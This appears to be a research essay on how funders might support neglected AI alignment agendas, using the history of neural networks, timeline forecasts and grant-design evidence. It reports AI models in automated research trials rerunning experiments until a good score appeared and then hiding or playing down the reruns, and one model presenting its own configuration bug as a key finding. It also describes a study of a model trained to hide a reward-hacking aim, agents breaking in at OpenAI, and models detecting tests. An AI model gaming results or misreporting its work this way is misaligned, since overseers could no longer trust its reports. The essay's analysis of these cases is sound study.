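One use would be to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent takes an action *a*, the Scientist AI considers the theories *T* that could explain what it has observed and calculates the chance of harm:

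$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid \text{data})\,P(\text{harm} \mid T_i, a)$$

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and under them an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 50% chance of causing harm, respectively. The overall chance of harm is about 5.3%, nearly all of it from the least likely theory. If the limit were, say, 1%, the Scientist AI would block the action, while a system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and go ahead.

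Bengio's proposal faces two large difficulties. First, a realistic problem has far too many theories to list, so a network would have to learn to approximate the sum over them, and its errors might be worst in the unusual cases that matter most. Second, someone could make a system without goals part of one that has them by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some end and carrying out each answer. The proposal therefore needs companies or governments to refrain from doing this, even though customers are paying for agents.

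The agenda has produced few papers, though not for lack of money. Arb Research lists two outputs for 2025, one of them from another group. LawZero started with about $30 million from backers that included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. That is about six times what CIFAR gave Hinton's whole network over ten years, according to Hinton's own list.

Bengio's fame surely helped, as Hinton's standing helped with CIFAR in 2004. An eminent scientist can win funding for a minority agenda from funders who would not read the same proposal from a stranger. This helps the agendas that eminent scientists happen to like, but not a student in Hinton's position in 1973.

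### Is convergence a good sign?

Some researchers see agreement as evidence of progress. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from very different directions to basically the same problem. He thinks people in the field tend to converge because they learn where the real obstacles are. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, gives a similar account, quoted by Arb Research. For a decade he had watched research partnerships drift apart, but in the spring of 2025 he and his colleagues seemed to have "arrived at a shared space".

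On this view, researchers should work on whatever looks most promising to them rather than spread out for the sake of variety. If someone has spent years failing to recruit a single colleague to an idea, that is some evidence against the idea. Variety also has a drawback. Nate Soares of MIRI complained in 2023 that talented newcomers to alignment nearly always pursued their own directions, so four times as many people did not get the job done four times as fast.

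Wentworth's and Demski's examples don't clearly support trusting the majority, though, because both men converged with colleagues on theoretical questions that at most a few dozen people work on, while hundreds converged on iterative alignment. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Wentworth's account meets that condition to some extent, but Demski's circle talked constantly, and most of the 500 people in iterative alignment work on what their employers assign them.

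The objection about scarce talent is stronger, and in Kitcher's model its force depends on how much one researcher adds to each method's chance of success. In the example above, the tenth researcher on method A added almost nothing, so moving that person to B barely reduced A's chance. Suppose instead that each researcher adds six percentage points to A's chance, up to the same 60%, and that one person gives B a chance of only 0.5%. Moving someone then cuts the overall chance of success from 60% to about 54%. Coefficient Giving's view of the field is closer to this second example. It reports more promising projects than people to carry them out, and it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The first example seems to fit iterative alignment better, since one more person among 500 is unlikely to matter much. The second could easily fit control, which may have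 as few as five people.

Advocates of neglected approaches reply that the value of the best agenda matters, rather than the average, because the field needs only one to work. If the value of agendas follows a bell curve, going from 10 to 40 of them raises the expected value of the best one from about 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a few agendas are worth vastly more than the rest, the gain is larger. Under one common formula for such lopsided distributions, four times as many attempts roughly double the value of the best.

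That reasoning treats new agendas as random draws, but experts have either looked at the neglected ones and passed them over or never noticed them. AE Studio's own researchers accept that some approaches are neglected for good reason. The argument works best for ideas that nobody has examined. A funder can often find out whether an idea has been examined by asking for the objection to it and checking whether anyone has tested that objection.

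AE Studio recruits engineers and neuroscientists who were not going to join an established alignment team, and its consulting clients indirectly pay their salaries. Tsimerman's institute would do something similar with mathematicians. Neither takes many people away from the agendas that most experts prefer.

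## How far the lesson holds for alignment research

Neural network research had decades to succeed, so a funder who missed one chance to support it usually got another. Alignment researchers may have only a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, reports that all six forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the six gave even odds of it arriving before 2029.

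The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how fast the AI company Anthropic is improving its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that the pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

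The forecasters' record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their dates also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months of new evidence. A deadline of a few years is likely enough for a funder to plan for, though a funder shouldn't treat 2027 as settled.

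### Three years instead of thirty

Suppose a neglected agenda needs 30 years on average to succeed, and that success is equally likely to come at any moment, however long people have already worked on it. If something speeds the work up by a factor of *s*, the chance of success within *t* years is

$$1 - e^{-st/30}$$

Without any speed-up, the chance within three years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If AI labour makes the work go ten times faster, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

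This is generous to slow agendas, because it assumes that one breakthrough is enough. Neural networks needed several, and some had to wait for others. Nobody could work out good starting weights for deep networks before there was a way to train them. If the agenda instead needs three breakthroughs in a row, each taking ten years on average, the total is still 30 years but the early chances are much worse:

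| Speed-up | One breakthrough | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 18% | 2% |
| 3.2 times | 27% | 7% |
| 10 times | 63% | 58% |

So the case for funding a slow agenda depends heavily on the speed-up, and also on whether the deadline moves. If there is a one-in-five chance that a pause or a technical obstacle gives the field ten more years, the chance of a single breakthrough without any speed-up rises from about 10% to 15%. Nearly half of that 15% comes from the scenario with extra time.

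In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that an AI company needs about ten times as much research labour to double its pace of progress. A company's models improve because it uses more computing power and because its researchers find better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

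Her square rule implies that ten times the labour speeds up experimental research by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. That gives an agenda based on experiments a 27% chance of success within three years, or 7% if it needs three breakthroughs. Theoretical work needs fewer experiments, so it could get closer to the full tenfold gain, but only if AI is good at the kind of theory involved.

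### Mathematics and machine learning as test cases

Mathematics gives the best reason to expect a large speed-up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had set its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

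Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A funder could afford to try thousands of neglected ideas at that price.

But most neglected ideas in alignment are not theorems that only need a proof. The program Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, so a person has to check only that the statement means what it should. For OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function, that statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Alignment has no standard definition of a system that accepts correction. MIRI's researchers spent years on the off-switch problem largely because each precise version of the goal turned out to permit something they didn't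 want. A faster prover would have helped them find the flaws sooner, but they would still have had to work out what the goal should be.

People also have to understand a result before they can use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects some once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas. On an alignment agenda with a three-year deadline, researchers would have to absorb results quickly as well as produce them quickly.

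Machine learning is closer to most alignment research, and AI working alone has done much worse there. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models a strong existing training method and asked them to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups.

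Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then tested models on Epoch's own work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

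These results don't contradict METR's. At Anthropic, AI helps experienced people who choose the questions and notice when an answer is wrong, while Epoch's models had to do everything themselves. Owen and Bye also stress that the models are improving fast, so any conclusion about models working alone may be out of date within months. For now, an agenda with no human researchers gains almost nothing from AI labour, and it needs at least a few to gain much.

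### Using AI to test neglected ideas

AI is still worth using to try out ideas that nobody has time for. A funder could ask the supporters of each neglected agenda for the cheapest experiment that might change a sceptic's mind, then pay for agents to run it. Epoch's trial used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time per model, so a trial of that size for each of the 70 or so agendas on Arb Research's list might cost well under $1 million in total.

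False negatives would be the worst danger. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in its training data, tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. A funder who relied on that trial would have wrongly concluded that the method doesn't work. Neglected ideas are especially vulnerable to this, because hardly anyone would repeat the experiment.

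A funder can guard against false negatives by including methods known to work, and against false positives by including methods known to be useless. If the agents reject a good method or praise a useless one, their verdicts on the neglected ideas deserve little weight. People would still have to check the promising results, and the best qualified are the few who work on the agenda, who are not neutral. To limit bias, a critic and a supporter could agree on the experiment beforehand.

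Funders could also save money to buy AI labour later, when it will be better. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the value of spending charitable money on AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself. Even if AI soon outperforms the best human researchers and could continue each agenda from a clear written account, funders have a reason to keep people employed in several agendas until the better tools arrive. The AI doing the work might itself be misaligned, and somebody has to be able to tell a sound alignment result from one that only looks sound.

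### A contest that dissenters could win

The ImageNet contest ended an argument about neural networks because a team whose methods most of the field distrusted could win it publicly. Alignment research has no similar contest, but some existing experiments could become one.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that guides training, and to conceal that this was its aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the hidden aim, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. A public version of this exercise might have 200 models, half of them with planted aims of many kinds. Organisers would score each team on how many aims it found and how many models it wrongly flagged. A three-person group with an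 odd theory could enter on the same terms as a company.

Another experiment tests supervision. In 2023 OpenAI used a small model to train a much more capable one, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap that the training closes:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one would get 90% right if it learned from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one's flawed answers, the method has closed half the 30-point gap.

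Both tests would let a minority method beat a popular one in public, but they would settle less than ImageNet did. A network that recognises 100,000 unseen photographs can probably recognise the next one, whereas a method that finds planted aims in today's models may miss an aim that arose by itself in a far more capable model, especially one that can detect that it is in a contest. Any popular contest would also attract people who tune their methods to it, and it would offer nothing to researchers whose ideas concern systems that don't exist yet. Those researchers could set formal problems with prizes and have a computer check the proofs, but a proof wouldn't show whether the problem was the right one.

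If no convincing test is possible, the history of neural networks is much less useful as advice. It suggests starting small and spending more when results improve, as a funder could have done between 2006 and 2011. Without results that people can trust, a funder would have to keep every minority agenda small forever or expand some of them on judgement alone, as Japan's trade ministry did with the Fifth Generation.

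A minority method in alignment can help without outperforming the majority one, because a company can use several safeguards together, whereas an image recognition program needs only one method. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if they fail in the same situations, they still miss 10%. A minority agenda that rests on different assumptions can therefore be worth funding even if its method is no better than the popular one. Researchers can already partly check whether it would add protection by comparing which cases each method misses.

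### Agendas that suit today's models

Today's language models may help some alignment agendas more than others, both as objects of study and as research assistants, much as graphics chips once favoured neural networks. Hong and colleagues found that models assist best with clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, so they help most where researchers already know what to measure. Suppose 500 people work on one agenda and five on another, and AI makes the first group ten times as productive but the second only twice. The ratio of effective effort grows from 100:1 to 500:1, although nobody has changed their mind about which agenda is better. A funder who then compares their recent output will think the smaller one has stalled.

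Mathematical agendas may be an exception. The learning-theoretic agenda has about three researchers, who have long had more questions than time, and some of those questions are already precise enough for a prover. At OpenAI's rate of 372 results from 4,000 problems, a list of 100 conjectures would yield about nine results for perhaps $10,000 to $100,000. The agenda's problems may be harder or easier than the ones OpenAI chose, but the trial is cheap enough to run anyway. Conceptual work, such as deciding what counts as an agent or a goal, is most likely to fall behind, because it has no experiment to automate and no statement to prove.

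Work that needs no frontier model is also cheaper to fund. Five theorists at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, cost $1 million, about the same as the highest estimate for Hinton's CIFAR network. They also don't depend on a company for access to its newest model. But a theorist who never tests an idea on real systems may work for ten years without discovering that no real system has the problem they are studying.

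The cost of hiring researchers can also rise quickly. AI companies compete for good mathematicians and engineers, and no fellowship can match the companies' pay. Hinton had no such offers in the 1970s, but a doctoral student with his abilities today would have to turn down a very large salary to work on an unpopular idea. Some will, but a funder can't assume that supporting such people will cost as little as it did then.

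### When a vindicated idea is dangerous

The argument from neural networks assumes that their success was a benefit, and Hinton himself now has doubts about that. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk of AI coming to control people. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with a familiar excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was probably right, since the group in Lugano was getting similar results without him.

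A funder who cared mainly about safety might not have wanted neural networks to prevail over symbolic AI. Much of today's alignment research exists because nobody can read a network's weights the way they could read a set of rules. The experts who preferred symbolic AI underestimated how well neural networks would work, but we can't infer from that mistake whether the success of neural networks made the world safer.

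Alignment agendas can have the same problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, showed how to train a system from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Developers used the method to train models to follow instructions, and it is one reason ChatGPT became popular in 2022. It made models more useful and less likely to produce abuse, but also brought in the money and competition that have shortened everyone's deadlines. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether it reduced the danger overall.

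Backers of neural networks could be judged by whether the research worked. An alignment funder also has to consider who would use a successful method and for what. AE Studio's preferred methods make models more capable as well as safer, so they could speed up development, and Bengio's Scientist AI could give good advice to someone who wants to do harm. These concerns don't justify refusing all support, but they are reasons to consider the consequences of success before making the first grant, while the answer can still affect the design.

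### Ways to protect minority agendas

Ordinary review tends to disadvantage new ideas. At a leading American medical school, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who gave 2,130 scores. Highly novel proposals got lower scores than others. Because the assignment was random, this is unlikely to be the result of a few harsh reviewers getting the novel proposals. The study doesn't show that those proposals deserved higher scores, since most novel ideas may really be worse. But a funder who wants to support some of them has to select proposals differently.

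An odd but good proposal is more likely to be funded if several funders judge it independently. If each funder has a 10% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The variety of neural networks' backers is the main historical evidence for having several funders, but it is only suggestive.

Having more funders also makes it easier for harmful projects to get money. If four funders reject a proposal as dangerous, a fifth can still fund it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A reasonable compromise is for funders to share warnings about danger but not opinions about whether an idea will work, so that one funder's doubts about its promise don't spread to the rest.

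Shared services can undo funders' independence from one another. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, lets donors join without committing money in advance, split the cost of projects and defer to evaluators with good records. Each donor keeps control of their own giving, and the platform could help small donors who have no staff. But if all five funders in the example deferred to the same evaluator, the chance of a grant would fall back to 10%. The platform will protect minority agendas only if donors choose evaluators who disagree with one another.

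A funder can reserve, say, 10% of its budget for agendas that most of its reviewers consider unpromising. One version gives each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal whatever the others think. The Villum Foundation in Denmark does this, and also hides applicants' names from reviewers. Golden tickets suit minority agendas because averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal with scores of 10, 3 and 2 averages 5, and loses to one with three scores of 6. There is little trial evidence on whether the ticket winners do better work than the proposals they displace.

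Applicants will adapt their proposals to any reserved share of funding, as they did to the System Development Foundation's preferences. A fund for neglected alignment research would attract popular work under new names. Measuring neglect by counting staff and past grants would help, but it would also favor ideas that are neglected because they are bad. The golden ticket partly avoids this problem, since at least one expert has to believe in the idea.

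Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute chooses people rather than projects, funds them for five years and is lenient if their first term is unproductive. Its scientists produced far more highly cited papers, but also more that were rarely cited, which is consistent with taking bigger risks. However, the institute didn't choose its scientists at random, so some of the difference may come from better selection or more money.

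A five-year fellowship that starts now ends in 2031, four years after the AI Futures Project's date. It is a poor way to get a result by then, but a good way to keep someone available in case that date moves. The funder also risks paying for another Cyc, and could reduce that risk by offering fellowships to an idea's critics as well as its believers.

In a lottery among sound proposals, reviewers reject the weak ones and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants this way since 2013, and 63% of applicants surveyed approved. The argument for a lottery is that reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably. In one American experiment, 43 reviewers scored 25 cancer research proposals that had all eventually won funding. Two scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for two different ones.

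Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among these funded projects, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. This is evidence against awarding grants by lottery, because it shows that expert rankings contain some information that a lottery would discard. Citations are a poor measure of an unpopular idea's value, but nobody has a better one for so many grants. In alignment, a lottery also wouldn't protect an agenda that reviewers consider unsound, because its proposals would fail the first screening and never enter the draw.

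Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small technology companies by comparing firms ranked just above and just below the cut-off for funding. The first grant, of $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, apparently because it paid for a prototype. A second grant of $1 million made little measurable difference. This is some of the best evidence that small early grants can be good value, although a company building a prototype gets clearer feedback than an alignment theorist does.

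Steady success would have been the wrong test for neural networks, so reviewers would do better to ask at each review point whether the known obstacle is still the right one, whether the researchers have learned anything about it, and whether they would now choose a different method. Small grants also take a lot of staff time. A grantmaker who spends two weeks on each $200,000 grant can give away about $5 million a year, a sixth of the $30 million that Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct. This design is therefore hardest to use for the funders with the most money.

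The golden ticket is probably the best design for those funders to start with. It needs no extra staff, its spending is limited to a fixed share, and it records in advance which expert believed in which idea. Within a decade, that record would also provide the count of successes and failures that the history of neural networks lacks.

### More money, mostly from the same place

Funding is growing fast enough to change which problems matter. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving,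 expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes non-profits preparing to expand.

Most of this money won't go to alignment. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, and it has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. But even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and training in 2025.

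Now that alignment funding is plentiful, a funder's worst mistake may be to miss a good idea because nobody had time to look at it, rather than to waste money, as it was likely to be when money was scarce. Funding 20 minority agendas at $1 million a year each would cost about 1% of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026, so money is no longer a good reason to refuse them. Too few people can do the work, supervise newcomers or judge a proposal from outside their own field.

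Several funders are responding by giving applicants more places to apply. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, with the stated aim of countering the concentration of talent and computing. It gives priority to AI-first projects and to people who will work at one of its hubs, so it will suit some minority agendas but not, for example, a mathematician based in Helsinki. Paying more people to judge proposals would probably help more than creating another fund with the same few advisers.

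The new money also ties safety funders' budgets to the value of AI companies. Stan points out that OpenAI brought in two organisations to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents, and that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose next wave of money depends on AI companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that most large safety donors are heavily exposed to AI. He asked advisers how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One adviser reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher.

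Another of Chen's advisers suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is true of urgent work on the next generation of models, but funding for slow agendas would be worth more, because a crash would probably push the deadline back. In the earlier example, having 13 years instead of three raises an agenda's chance of success from 10% to 35%. A crash would thus leave funders with the least to give in the years when slow research is most likely to succeed.

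Donors could address this now by selling some of their AI shares and reserving the money for minority agendas. Supporting the same 20 agendas for ten years would cost $200 million, about 11% of the giving expected in 2026. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, most of the reserve would come too late to matter if paid out over the full ten years, but donors could release it early to buy AI labour for those agendas. If progress stalls, the reserve would pay for people who would otherwise have to leave.
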